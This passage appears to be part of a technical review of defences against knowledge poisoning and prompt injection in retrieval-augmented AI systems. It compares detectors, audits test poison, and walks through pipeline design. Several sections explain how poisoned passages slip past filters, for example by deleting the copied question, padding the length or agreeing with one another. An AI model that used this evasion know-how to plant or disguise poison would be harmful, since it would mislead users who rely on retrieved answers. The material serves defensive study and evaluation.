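Four clean pages about Everest could trigger an alarm in the same way. At the balanced setting, TRACE caught 88.1% of poisoned sets and wrongly flagged 13.2% of clean ones, averaged over three models and three datasets. In about 40% of the false alarms, the word it identified was part of the correct answer. Chen and colleagues then collected 17 clean sets in which at least three documents supported the correct answer, and tested them with three models. TRACE flagged 20 of the 51 cases (39.2%). The sample is small, but the result fits the method, which measures agreement between documents but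 cannot judge whether what they agree on is true.

Stricter thresholds lowered the ordinary false-positive rate to 7.7%. The mix of retrieved documents affects the rates even more, as these tests with the balanced thresholds show.

| Retrieved set under attack | True-positive rate | False-positive rate on clean sets of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 documents, 5 of them inserted by the attacker | 88.1% | 13.2% |
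| 10 documents, 5 inserted | 99.3% | 58.3% |
| 20 documents, 5 inserted | 99.4% | 84.8% |
| 5 documents, 3 inserted | 23.0% | 13.2% |
| 5 documents, 1 inserted | 10.0% | 13.2% |

With 20 documents, a word is much more likely to appear in four of them by chance. TRACE flagged sets with a single poisoned document less often than clean sets. Looser thresholds raised the detection rate on those sets to 68.4%, but TRACE identified the attacker's answer in only 7.6% of cases. Most of the alarms must have come from other words that happened to recur, and similar words would probably trigger alarms on clean sets too.

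TRACE was faster than RAGForensics with Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. It took 1 second per question with Phi-4-mini, while RAGForensics took about 6, and 9 seconds with Qwen-3.5-4B, while RAGForensics took 17. TRACE also caught at least as many attacks in every test, although Chen and colleagues ran the comparison with looser thresholds than the balanced ones. Speed matters more for TRACE because it checks every question, while RAGForensics checks only reported answers. Retrieving 20 documents raised TRACE's average time to 50 seconds, which is too slow for most users. Chen and colleagues recommend using TRACE as a first screen for coordinated poison, followed by another check.

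### When the answering model is closed

An operator without internal access to the answering model can still read the internals of another model that processes the same documents.

Many RAG systems already include such a model, the reranker, which operators can usually run themselves. CEG-RAG, a detector by Moradi and colleagues, reads the reranker's activations. It uses multi-instance learning, which trains on labelled sets. In general, the labels need only show whether a set of five documents contains poison, not which ones are poisoned. Over many sets, the detector learns which documents account for the label, because similar documents recur in poisoned sets but not in clean ones.

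CEG-RAG can therefore flag a poisoned retrieved set and locate the suspicious chunks, which it replaces before the main model answers. On MS-MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, its true-positive rates were above 85% for detecting poisoned sets and above 88.4% for locating chunks. Moradi and colleagues describe its false-positive rate as very low. It reduced the attack success rate by 89% on average. The operator can also change the answering model without retraining the detector. But a reranker judges relevance, so its activations may reveal a suspiciously close match with the question more readily than a false claim. They also can't show whether the answering model treated the document as true.

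Choudhary and colleagues tested AV Filter with an open model standing in for a closed one. GPT-4o answered the questions, while Mistral-7B processed the same documents and supplied the attention weights for the filter. On RealtimeQA, the original attack's success rate fell from 27% to 9% and accuracy under attack rose from 56% to 61%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 70% to 63%. The results resemble those for Mistral-7B itself, so poison that attracts one model's attention often seems to sway another model too.

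A third approach uses a separate model to process the finished answer. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) calls this model the observer. It processes the retrieved documents, the question and the answer in one pass, without generating any text. The detector averages the observer's activations, often called hidden states, at a middle layer over the tokens of the answer. A small linear classifier, called a probe, uses the average to estimate whether the documents support the answer.

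Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probe on 15,090 answers in which people had marked unsupported statements. On 2,700 other answers from six models, it reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894, depending on the observer, and took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer. When they asked the same observers directly whether an answer contained anything unsupported, the AUROC was only 0.42 to 0.73, though they tried just one prompt. The probe also worked for closed models, with an AUROC of 0.81 on GPT-4's answers. Leaving a model's answers out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

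These figures measure grounding, which means that the documents support the answer. Poisoning separates grounding from truth.

| Retrieved documents | Answer | Do the documents support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Everest | Everest | Yes | Yes |
| Name Everest | Fuji | No | No |
| Name Fuji (poisoned) | Fuji | Yes | No |
| Name Fuji (poisoned) | Everest | No | Yes |

If poisoned documents support the answer "Fuji", a perfect grounding probe would accept "Fuji" and flag "Everest", the answer a model would give if it resisted the attack. The probe would therefore be wrong in both cases if it were used to detect poisoning.

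The observer design could still be useful if someone trained it on labelled cases of poisoning, which Rathmayr and colleagues didn't try. One such detector could serve several answering models, including closed ones, whereas RevPRAG must be retrained for each. But the detector would depend on the particular observer model it was trained with. Even loading the same observer at a different numerical precision lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

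### Whether a probe works on new attacks and models

A probe's value depends largely on how well it detects attacks missing from its training data. The best recent evidence comes from prompt injection, where probes probably do better than they would on a false passage about Fuji, because injected commands are easier to recognise than false statements.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recognise when an AI agent had just read an injected command. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and chat. They trained the probes on eight combinations of application, attack and agent instructions, then tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 across eight open models with 2 billion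 to 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are slightly inflated because the team reported results from the layer that did best on the test data.

A probe on one small model, Qwen3-8B, worked about as well on transcripts from the other models as their own probes did. This supports using an open model as a stand-in for a closed one. Probes in other studies also generalised beyond their training data. *BASIS* (2026) reports that attention probes trained on one of six types of injection also recognised the other five. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a probe for malicious prompts reached an AUROC of 0.912 on datasets left out of its training.

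A probe can also do well on a new test partly by picking up features of the conversation other than the injection. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained the same kind of probe as Dong and colleagues on six open models, again using AgentDojo. They also built a classifier that used no wording from the text, only seven numbers about the conversation, such as how far it had progressed and how long the latest text was. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable points and make the text longer, even when the attacks and applications are new.

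Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attacked conversation with the same point in a clean run of the same task. At the default threshold, the ordinary probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean versions in familiar applications and 70% in new ones, across the six models. The median AUROC in familiar applications dropped from 0.99 to 0.87, so the probes had learned something about injections, but much less than the standard test suggested.

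Adding matched clean cases and harmless text in the attack's format to the training data cut the false-alarm rate on clean versions to 17% in familiar applications and 6% in new ones. But in new applications, probes trained this way caught 58% of injections written as plain text, against 95% for the ordinary probes. Which probes did better also depended on the threshold. With a threshold set on normal traffic from the training applications, the improved probes caught 82% of the successful attacks in new applications and the ordinary ones 80%. The ordinary probes led by 87% to 74% when the threshold was set on the new application's own traffic.

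Some probes fail in new conditions. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on harmless tasks to predict when an agent would use a tool incorrectly. With Qwen2.5-14B, the AUROC was 0.70 both on harmless tasks and under prompt injection, and 0.73 when the tools were poisoned. Under a third attack, which overrode the system's instructions, it fell to 0.43, worse than guessing. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty reached 0.76 under the same attack. But uncertainty would be a poor way to detect poisoning, since Ren and colleagues found poisoned answers to be unusually confident.

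*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's paper on misuse detection, reports that no single method was best across all the changes in input it tested, which is another reason not to rely on one design. Attackers can also target the internal signals. Attacks that Choudhary and colleagues adapted to their own filter succeeded in up to 35% of cases.

For corpus poisoning, the closest equivalent to Kale and Vishwanath's comparison would pair each poisoned set with a clean one of the same length, format and degree of agreement. If a detector still separated the two, its signal would be much more likely to come from the poison. The published tests of D-SCAN and TRACE don't include such pairs, although Chen and colleagues' 17 sets of agreeing documents are a step in that direction.

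## Why published detection rates overstate performance

Researchers usually make the poisoned documents for a test in bulk, with one method, so the documents can share construction cues, which are features unrelated to whether a document is false, such as a typical length or a copied question. A detector that relies on these cues will do well in the test and badly against an attacker who writes differently. In October 2026 Kumar and Sahaym published an audit of 21 evaluations of defences, including those of TrustRAG, RAGOrigin and RevPRAG, and found construction cues in most of the tests whose poisoned documents they could reconstruct.

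### Two measures of test poison

The audit starts with the poisoned test documents, before any detector runs. Its first measure, containment, is the share of these documents that include their target question word for word, ignoring capitals, punctuation and extra spaces. A genuine page about Everest will rarely include the sentence "What is the name of the highest mountain?"

The second measure, length overlap, is the share of poisoned documents whose word counts fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean documents' word counts. If that range is 90 to 230 words and every poisoned document has about 40, the overlap is zero, and a program that only counts words can separate poisoned documents from clean ones.

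The copied question comes from the code that Zou and colleagues released with their attack. That code adds the target question to every passage it inserts, but their data files store the same passages without it. Two teams can therefore both report results against this attack even if only one tested passages containing the question.

At least eight of the 21 evaluations used poisoned documents that contained the question, including the evaluations of TrustRAG, RAGDefender, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, and the benchmark of 13 attacks. In five others, the poisoned documents did not contain the question but could be detected by their length or repetition. The tests of RobustRAG and RADAR, for example, repeated the false passage at least five times within a document. Two evaluations built their poisoned documents another way, and Kumar and Sahaym could not determine what the remaining six used.

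Twelve of the 21 also gave no false-positive rate at the operating point. This is understandable for a method such as PRA-RAG, which is designed to produce a good answer without classifying documents. The omission is serious for a filter, because a filter that deletes every document has a miss rate of zero.

According to the audit, near-perfect detection of poisoned documents that contain a cue is no evidence that the detector uses anything besides that cue. This is a narrower claim than saying that the detector uses the cue, which the cue's presence in the test data doesn't prove.

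### Deleting the copied question

To test how much the question matters, Kumar and Sahaym ran several filters on the original attack's passages for Natural Questions, first with the question included in each passage and then with only the question removed. The retriever still returned 93% of the shortened passages, so removing the question reduced the attack's reach only slightly in this small corpus. For comparison, they added a crude detector that only checks whether a document contains the user's question and breaks ties by the number of shared words.

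| Filter | Miss rate, question included | Miss rate, question deleted | False-positive rate, included | False-positive rate, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for the copied question | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Near-duplicate filter | 67.8% | 98.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
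| Contradiction filter | 93.5% | 86.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |

RAGuard, which looks for uneven perplexity and a suspiciously close match with the question, went from catching four in five poisoned documents to catching one in four, and its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. With the question included, the crude check missed fewer poisoned documents than RAGuard and wrongly flagged fewer clean ones, so a high score on this test is weak evidence of a good detector.

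These figures come from a re-implementation of RAGuard. Even with the question included, its miss rate is far above the 3.8% that Cheng and colleagues published for the retriever-tuned version of the attack. RAGuard is also one of the six cases in which the audit could not establish how the published test poison was made. The re-implementation does avoid one problem with the original description by setting the similarity threshold from clean documents that the retriever returned, rather than from a random sample of the corpus. The experiment therefore shows that a filter of this design depends heavily on the copied question, but not how much of the published 96% detection rate depended on that copying.

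A second group found the same weakness in its own system. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a defence with three layers: a check on incoming documents, a ranking by trust, and a panel of models that must agree on the answer. The defence cut the original attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. But all 500 poisoned documents received the same suspicion score, 0.5, which was also the threshold, and that score came entirely from the copied question.

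Without the question, the attack succeeded for 56% of questions on an undefended system and 62% on the defended one. Deleting the question lowered the attack's success rate by 23 points, but it also made the defence slightly worse than no defence. The second layer now rated the poisoned documents as more trustworthy than the clean ones because the poisoned ones agreed with one another. When the panel then detected a disagreement, the system discarded the document rated least trustworthy, which was a clean one.

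### How a ranking can survive when decisions fail

A filter can still rank most poisoned documents above clean ones, and so keep a high AUROC, when its threshold no longer separates the two. In this invented example, a filter gives ten documents suspicion scores between 0 and 1 and removes any that score above 0.5.

| Documents | Scores | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Five clean | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.30 | 0 |
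| Five poisoned, with a construction cue | 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 5 |
| The same five without the cue | 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | 0 |

With the cue, every poisoned document outscores every clean one, so the AUROC is 1. Without it, the poisoned document scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible pairs, and the AUROC is

$$\frac{23}{25} = 0.92.$$

The filter now misses all five poisoned documents, but a reader who saw only this number would think it had become slightly worse. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would catch all five again but would also remove one of the five clean documents.

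Kumar and Sahaym trained a small neural network to detect poisoned documents, using features that included document length. In their medical corpus, the poisoned documents were much shorter than the clean ones, and the network missed none of them. They then padded the poisoned documents with meaningless shuffled words to match the length of the clean ones. The AUROC was still 0.953, but the network missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents at its usual threshold. At a threshold allowing a 5% false-positive rate, it would have missed 32.1%.

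The network had learned to associate short documents with poison, so it treated length as evidence that a document was clean. Retraining it without length as an input cut its miss rate on the lengthened poisoned documents from 98.8% to 2.6%. A different kind of model, trained on the same features with length included, missed none of them. The failure therefore came from one detector's calibration, and the 98.6% can't be taken as typical of filters in general.

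RAGuard's failure was worse because it mostly lost the ability to rank poisoned documents apart from clean ones, and resetting a threshold only repairs a detector that still ranks them well. Once the question was removed, RAGuard would have missed 79.6% of the poisoned documents even with a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, up from 21.6%.

Construction cues also make it impossible to compare thresholds. In the example, with the cue present, any threshold from 0.31 to 0.90 gives the same perfect result. The same thing happened with the audit's own detector in 12 of 26 combinations of corpus and test poison, where three different rules for setting the threshold made identical decisions about every document. An operator can't use such a test to judge whether a threshold is good, and will find out only when less obvious poison arrives.

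### What held up

TrustRAG's clustering stage removed almost as much poison without the copied question as with it. Kumar and Sahaym ran the TrustRAG team's released code, unchanged, on sets of five clean and five poisoned passages. It removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages with the question and 98.0% without it, along with 12.2% of the clean passages in both cases. RAGDefender's released code removed 88.4% of the poisoned passages with the question and 83.0% without it.

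Both filters look for documents that resemble one another, and the five poisoned passages for each target question still did. But that resemblance comes from how the attack was built, and a single poisoned passage would not show it.

The results were worse in a more realistic test, which gave the filters only the retriever's five highest-scoring documents. The question had helped the poison reach this set, so deleting the question had two effects.

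| In the top five, per question | Question included | Question deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned passages retrieved | 4.79 | 2.40 |
| Poisoned passages left by TrustRAG | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Poisoned passages left by RAGDefender | 1.37 | 0.97 |

TrustRAG now removed 85% of the retrieved poisoned passages, down from 99%, and RAGDefender removed 60%, down from 71%. But fewer poisoned passages got past RAGDefender than before, because the retriever had returned only half as many. A detector's miss rate can rise while the system becomes safer, so readers need to consider the miss rate together with the number of poisoned documents retrieved.

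TrustRAG's near-perfect result with the question included also comes largely from questions for which all five retrieved passages were poisoned (86 of 100). The filter removed every passage for 84 questions, leaving the model with an empty context. Deleting five poisoned passages is correct, but a filter that always deleted everything would have scored just as well on those questions, and TrustRAG often empties clean sets too.

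### D-SCAN and RevPRAG

Detectors that use a model's internal signals can also pick up cues from how the test data was built, since the model processes the whole prompt. The poisoned documents used to test D-SCAN, the attention-based detector, had 119 to 162 words, while the clean ones all had 100. Word count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.999. D-SCAN's AUROC, measured on whole retrieved sets, was between 0.833 and 0.934, so a rule that flagged any set containing a document longer than 110 words would probably have beaten it.

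If D-SCAN had only been measuring document length, it should have scored higher than it did. But the attention density that Ren and colleagues measure depends directly on length, and their test can't separate the effect of length from that of the poison. To do that, they would have to repeat the test with documents of equal length.

RevPRAG is one of the six undetermined cases. Tan and colleagues say only that they followed Zou and colleagues' method, which could mean poisoned documents with or without the question in them. RevPRAG does better on the other criterion because it reports false-positive rates at the operating point throughout.

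Length may also be a cue here. The original attack's passages for Natural Questions have a median length of 36 words, including the question, against 81 for clean passages. But the gap on HotpotQA is nearly as large (42 words against 79), so length alone can't explain why detection using GPT2-XL's first layer worked well only on Natural Questions.

Tan and colleagues tested whether RevPRAG was merely distinguishing tidy text from untidy text. They had GPT-4o add spelling and grammar mistakes to half of the clean texts, affecting 10% of the words in each. RevPRAG still detected 96.9% to 98.9% of poisoned answers on the two models tested, with false-positive rates of 1.1% to 3.4%. This is useful evidence about fluency, but the test did not change the length of the poisoned texts or any questions copied into them.

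### Limits of the audit

The audit covers four corpora (general knowledge, medicine, finance and law) of 21,000 to 34,000 documents each, whereas published tests often use millions. Each result is based on 40 evaluation questions. Kumar and Sahaym used one retriever for the main tests, with no reranker. RAGuard's rise from 19% to 76% is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 40 questions. TrustRAG's rise from 0% to 7% is about 13 documents, which could come from a few questions.

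The audit team re-implemented seven of the defences and also ran the released versions of only two, TrustRAG and RAGDefender. Re-implementing a detector can easily introduce errors. An earlier draft of the audit reported that one embedding-based detector blocked 94.5% of clean medical documents, but the corrected figure is 3.5%. The team's version had too few clean documents to learn from. The team also generated its own poisoned text from published templates, except on Natural Questions, and this text may be easier to detect than a real attacker's.

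The two measures are poor predictors of how the miss rate will change once the cue is removed. Kumar and Sahaym checked 90 combinations of corpus, attack and defence, and the measures predicted the wrong direction of change in 40 of them, which is little better than chance. They therefore limit their claim to whole corpora, where the measures indicate which tests are likely to produce near-perfect scores, though this is based on only four cases. The measures are best used as a warning that a test may be too easy.

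### What an evaluation should report

Kumar and Sahaym propose six rules for reporting results:

1. Publish the containment and length measures for the poison as the attack inserts it, and say how much clean documents vary in length.
2. Remove at least two cues, one at a time, and report the results even when nothing changes.
3. Give the miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold a user would actually run, next to the AUROC.
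4. Say how many different values the detector's score takes, since a threshold means little if there are only a few.
5. Compare detectors at the same false-positive rate, or by the cost of their errors.
6. When altered poison evades a detector, check that the retriever still returns it and that it still makes the false claim.

The second rule exists because a single check can mislead. On the financial corpus, deleting the question raised the miss rate of the team's own detector by 42 percentage points, while matching the length raised it by one. On the medical corpus, deleting the question raised the miss rate by one point, while matching the length raised it by 98. A researcher who ran only the question-deletion check on medical documents would have concluded that the detector was sound.

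Matching the length also needs care, because the added text can itself affect a detector. When the team lengthened the medical poison with ordinary sentences, a perplexity filter missed 36% of it and RAGuard missed 52%. Both caught all of it when the same words were in random order. The misses occurred because fluent filler lowered the average perplexity, not because the text was longer. The team had presented the perplexity result as the main finding in an earlier draft, but withdrew it after this comparison.

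The sixth rule is meant to prevent exaggerating the danger. With both cues removed, the team's detector ranked medical poison no better than chance, but the retriever then returned only 18% of it. An attack that evades the filter by no longer matching the question mostly fails, because the retriever seldom returns the poisoned documents.

### Errors that a defence introduces

Even an accurate miss rate doesn't measure how a defence affects the answers. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) collected four answers to each question, using clean and poisoned documents, each with and without the defence. They kept the question, target answer and model the same across all four, so the comparison can reveal a wrong answer caused by the defence.

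The experiment used 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from Natural Questions, and Llama-3-8B answered each from five retrieved documents. The table shows how many HotpotQA answers contained the attacker's target answer.

| Retrieved documents | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| One poisoned passage inserted per question | 60 | 60 |
| Five poisoned passages inserted per question | 96 | 32 |

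With one poisoned passage, TrustRAG removed the target answer from 20 responses but introduced it into 20 others, so the total number of responses containing it did not change. Counting only the removals would suggest that TrustRAG blocked a third of the attacks. The keyword version of RobustRAG removed the target answer from 15 responses and introduced it into 15 others. With five poisoned passages, TrustRAG did much better, removing the target answer from 65 responses and introducing it into one.

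Comparing the extra harm that poison does with and without a defence can also mislead. A single poisoned passage raised the count from 17 to 60 without TrustRAG, an increase of 43, and from 29 to 60 with it, an increase of 31. The defence appears to have reduced the harm by 12 answers, but only because it made the answers worse when there was no poison.

In a variant of the test, the planted passage was meant to work only when combined with a genuine one. This attack produced 27 target answers. TrustRAG stopped 10 of them but introduced 20 new ones, leaving 37.

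### Mentioning a false answer and endorsing it

All these counts rely on string matching, which would treat "One document names Fuji, but this seems to be wrong" as a success for the attacker. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 responses that had changed when they switched TrustRAG on. String matching had scored 20 of them as prevented attacks and 20 as new errors, which suggested no net benefit. On their reading, TrustRAG had a modest net benefit, preventing 16 attacks and causing six errors. In the other 14 apparent errors, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

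They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer endorsed the target. The table gives the results with one poisoned passage inserted per question. The last row shows the results of simply instructing the model to be careful with unreliable evidence.

| Defence | HotpotQA: contains target | HotpotQA: endorses target | Natural Questions: contains target | Natural Questions: endorses target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
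| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |
| Cautious instruction | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |

The choice of measure changes the ranking. On Natural Questions, RobustRAG looks slightly better than TrustRAG by string matching but clearly worse by endorsement. Telling the model to be careful made results worse by both measures.

In a blind check of 100 answers, people agreed with the judge on 64 of the 69 endorsement questions where it gave a definite verdict, but it gave no definite verdict on another 26. It also gave no definite verdict on whether most of TrustRAG's answers to clean questions were correct (147 of 200 on HotpotQA and 139 of 200 on Natural Questions). TrustRAG tends to produce long explanations, which are hard to mark against a short reference answer. It is therefore still unclear whether TrustRAG protects users without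 making ordinary answers worse.

The study is also limited because Dahal and Xiong adapted the defences to a common set-up, so their results may not match those of the original systems, and because they did the human labelling themselves. Small mistakes in such a set-up can have large effects. An early version saved only the first line of each RobustRAG response, which lowered the HotpotQA count with one poisoned passage from 60 to 23 and would have made the defence look excellent.

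The same study tested detectors that look for an unusual gap or spread in the retriever's similarity scores. With thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 1%, two of them caught 59 of the 60 HotpotQA cases in which one inserted passage had produced the target answer. With five inserted passages, they caught none of 96. One poisoned passage's score stands out from those of four clean passages, but when all five are poisoned, there are no clean scores for comparison. The AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46, so adjusting the threshold would not have helped. Clustering filters have the opposite weakness, as they struggle when only one passage is poisoned. Testing with only one number of poisoned passages would therefore make either kind of detector look far better or far worse than it is.

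## Building an automated detection pipeline

Each kind of detector misses some attacks, so a pipeline for varied attacks needs more than one kind of check. Poisoned documents are rare, so the pipeline also has to find them without overwhelming its operator with false alarms, and then remove them from the corpus.

A sensible pipeline checks each document's origin when it arrives, screens the documents retrieved for each question, and then checks the answer. It then passes, blocks or escalates the case. After a confirmed attack, the operator traces the documents responsible, removes them, and retrains the detectors.

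### Checking origin on entry

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), designed for government agencies, borrows a method from software security, where developers sign their code so that users can verify where it came from. A publisher signs a record containing a hash of the document, the publisher's name and the date. When the document arrives, the system recomputes the hash and rejects the document if the text has changed or the signature is invalid. It also removes hidden text that a model would read but a person would not see.

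The system multiplies a document's similarity score by the trust level of its source, which ranges from 1.0 for federal law to 0.1 for unsigned material. An unsigned page with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.09, while an agency page with a similarity of 0.7 and a trust level of 0.8 would score 0.56.

Signatures do not stop an insider who can sign documents. In Patil's tests, origin checks alone stopped all the unsigned and forged documents, but insider attacks still succeeded for 8% to 11% of questions, the same as with no defence. Patil therefore added content checks, which flag a new document if it covers the same subject as a trusted one without being nearly identical, if few other documents support it, or if it differs greatly from what the corpus usually contains on that subject. With these checks, every attack that added a document failed.

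An insider who changed single numbers in 20 existing documents succeeded on 17.5% of questions, because the content checks cover only new documents. Patil suggests storing a hash of every document and requiring fresh approval for any change, which would expose such edits.

The test used only 500 passages and 63 attack documents, and its signatures were simulated. Its false-positive rate of 0% means little, because the content checks run only on new documents and the paper describes no legitimate new ones. A rule that flags new documents for resembling trusted ones without matching them would probably flag many legitimate updates.

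Patil also argues that if a share $p$ of the corpus has valid signatures, attacks by outsiders can succeed at no more than $1-p$ times their former rate. This is doubtful for any system that still accepts unsigned documents, since the original attack needed only five poisoned documents per question, however large the corpus was. Origin checks suit a private corpus with few publishers, but hardly any pages on the open web carry signatures, so a pipeline that draws on the open web has to rely mostly on its later checks.

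### Screening the retrieved set

The next check runs on the documents retrieved for each question. Kumar and Sahaym timed several filters on a desktop processor without a GPU and measured how many clean documents each flagged. The table shows their results under the original attack, averaged over four corpora.

| Filter | Clean documents flagged | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.3% | 0.50 s |
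| RAGDefender | 5.7% | 0.02 s |
| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | 9.8% | 0.49 s |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 24.4% | 0.13 s |
| Contradiction filter | 42.0% | 7.26 s |

These rates apply to single documents, and a question involves several. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of clean documents and its errors are independent, the share of clean questions that lose at least one of ten documents is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

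Most of the filters in the table flag far more than 1%, so marking suspect documents and passing on the screen's scores would be safer than deleting the documents immediately. The fast filters can run on every question, and the contradiction filter only on those that already look suspicious.

The screen should also examine more documents than the model will read. *TRIS*, which describes a three-layer filter, reports attack success rates of 85% to 93% when the system retrieved only five documents, because clustering so few was unreliable. With ten or more, the rate stayed at 3% to 4%.

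### Checking the answer

Poison that gets past the screen still has to change the answer. *RAGuard*, the layered defence that shares its name with Cheng and colleagues' filter, includes a check called ZKIP that looks for this effect without access to the model's internals. The model answers once from all the retrieved documents and then once more with each document left out. Each document $i$ gets the score

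$$A_i = (1 - s_i) + 0.5\,\max(0, \Delta H_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity between the two answers and $\Delta H_i$ is the drop in the model's uncertainty when the document is missing. ZKIP removes the document with the highest score.

Suppose one passage about Fuji makes the model answer "Fuji". Without that passage, the model answers "Everest", the similarity between the two answers is 0.4, and the uncertainty drops by 0.2. The passage scores 0.6 for the change in answer plus 0.1 for the drop in uncertainty, or 0.7 in total. Leaving out any other document changes nothing, so the others score 0. But if there are two Fuji passages, the model still answers "Fuji" when either one is missing, so neither stands out. ZKIP can also flag a legitimate document. If only one page states a company's travel budget, leaving that page out changes the answer, so it gets the highest score.

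ZKIP reduced the attack success rate to zero in every test on Natural Questions. But the attacks succeeded on only 3% to 10% of questions against undefended embedding-based retrievers, so there was little to prevent. The tests did not include Zou and colleagues' attack, which uses five agreeing passages, the kind of coordinated poison that ZKIP handles worst.

The paper also excludes six kinds of attack from its scope:

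- manipulation of opinions;
- injected instructions;
- floods of irrelevant documents that crowd out useful ones;
- triggers;
- malicious questions from users;
- attacks tuned with access to a model's gradients.

An operator who installed only ZKIP would have no tested protection against most of the attack families in the earlier table. Listing those families shows which other checks the pipeline needs.

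Systems that store their corpus as a graph need a different check. They extract entities, such as mountains and countries, and the relationships between them, then answer questions by following a chain of relationships. *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) proposes HoG-GRAG, which splits a question into ordered steps and looks for inconsistencies at each one. For example, "How tall is the world's highest mountain?" becomes "Which mountain is the highest in the world?" and "How tall is it?" If a poisoned relationship makes Fuji the answer to the first step, the second step will correctly give Fuji's height, 3,776 metres, and a check on that last fact alone would find nothing wrong. HoG-GRAG removes the corrupted entities and relationships and adds only the evidence needed to complete the chain. Noughabi and colleagues report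 that it recovers much of the performance lost to poisoning.

### Why most alarms would be false

Published tests often include poison in half of the cases, but real attackers probably target very few questions. Let $b$ be the base rate, the share of questions for which the system retrieves poison. If a detector has a true-positive rate $t$ and a false-positive rate $f$, the share of its alarms that are true is

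$$\frac{bt}{bt + (1-b)f}.$$

A hypothetical pipeline screens a million questions, of which 1 in every 10,000 involves poison. Its first detector has a true-positive rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1%, close to the headline figures for RevPRAG. A second detector, with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, checks only the cases that the first one flagged.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
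|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 98 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Both detectors, independent errors | 88 | 100 | 47% |
| Both detectors, many shared errors | 88 | 5,000 | 1.7% |

With the first detector alone, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours to find 98 attacks. An independent second check would reduce this to about 16 hours but increase the number of missed attacks from 2 to 12. A single detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 to achieve a similar share of true alarms.

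The last row shows what happens if the second detector wrongly flags half of the first one's false alarms instead of 1% of them. This could easily happen, because the 1% is an average over all clean questions, while the second detector receives only questions that the first has flagged. For example, unpoisoned pages that agree with each other can set off both a clustering filter and TRACE.

### Whether extra layers help

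*TriShieldRAG* gives direct evidence of shared errors. The panel in its last layer has three models from different companies. The table shows the results on Natural Questions when the poisoned documents lacked the copied question and so got past the first layer.

| Poisoned documents among five | Attack success | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
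| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The three models agreed slightly more when every document was poisoned than when every document was clean. They had been trained separately, but they were all reading the same false documents. High agreement was therefore almost useless for judging whether the answer was right.

The panel also caused errors without any attack. For 11 of 100 clean questions, the models disagreed for harmless reasons such as wording, so the system discarded a clean document. On HotpotQA, the attack without the copied question succeeded for 85% of questions with all three layers and 86% with none.

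A second check is more likely to be independent of the first if it uses different evidence, such as a document's origin, the model's own knowledge or, as in RobustRAG, the answers the model gives from each document separately. Sending the same documents to another model adds much less.

The layers in *TRIS* use partly different evidence. Layer 1 clusters the documents with a second embedding model and keeps the largest cluster. Layer 2 removes documents whose opening words closely match the question. In layer 3, a language model answers from memory and rejects documents that strongly contradict its answer, unless they show signs of a legitimate update. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions for the original attack and for the version tuned to the retriever.

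| Layers in use | Original attack | Tuned attack | Time added per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 74% | – |
| 1 | 33% | 57% | 0.01 s |
| 2 | 4% | 71% | 0.01 s |
| 3 | 68% | 71% | 2.9 s |
| 1 and 2 | 3% | 53% | 0.01 s |
| 1 and 3 | 11% | 28% | 2.3 s |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 9% | 28% | 15.2 s |

Adding layer 3 to the other two layers raised the original attack's success rate from 3% to 9%. With 100 questions, that increase could be due to chance, but the rise from 12% to 31% on HotpotQA is very unlikely to be. The paper attributes the increase to layer 3 sometimes discarding clean passages that differ from what the model learned in training, which leaves fewer clean passages to counter the remaining poisoned ones.

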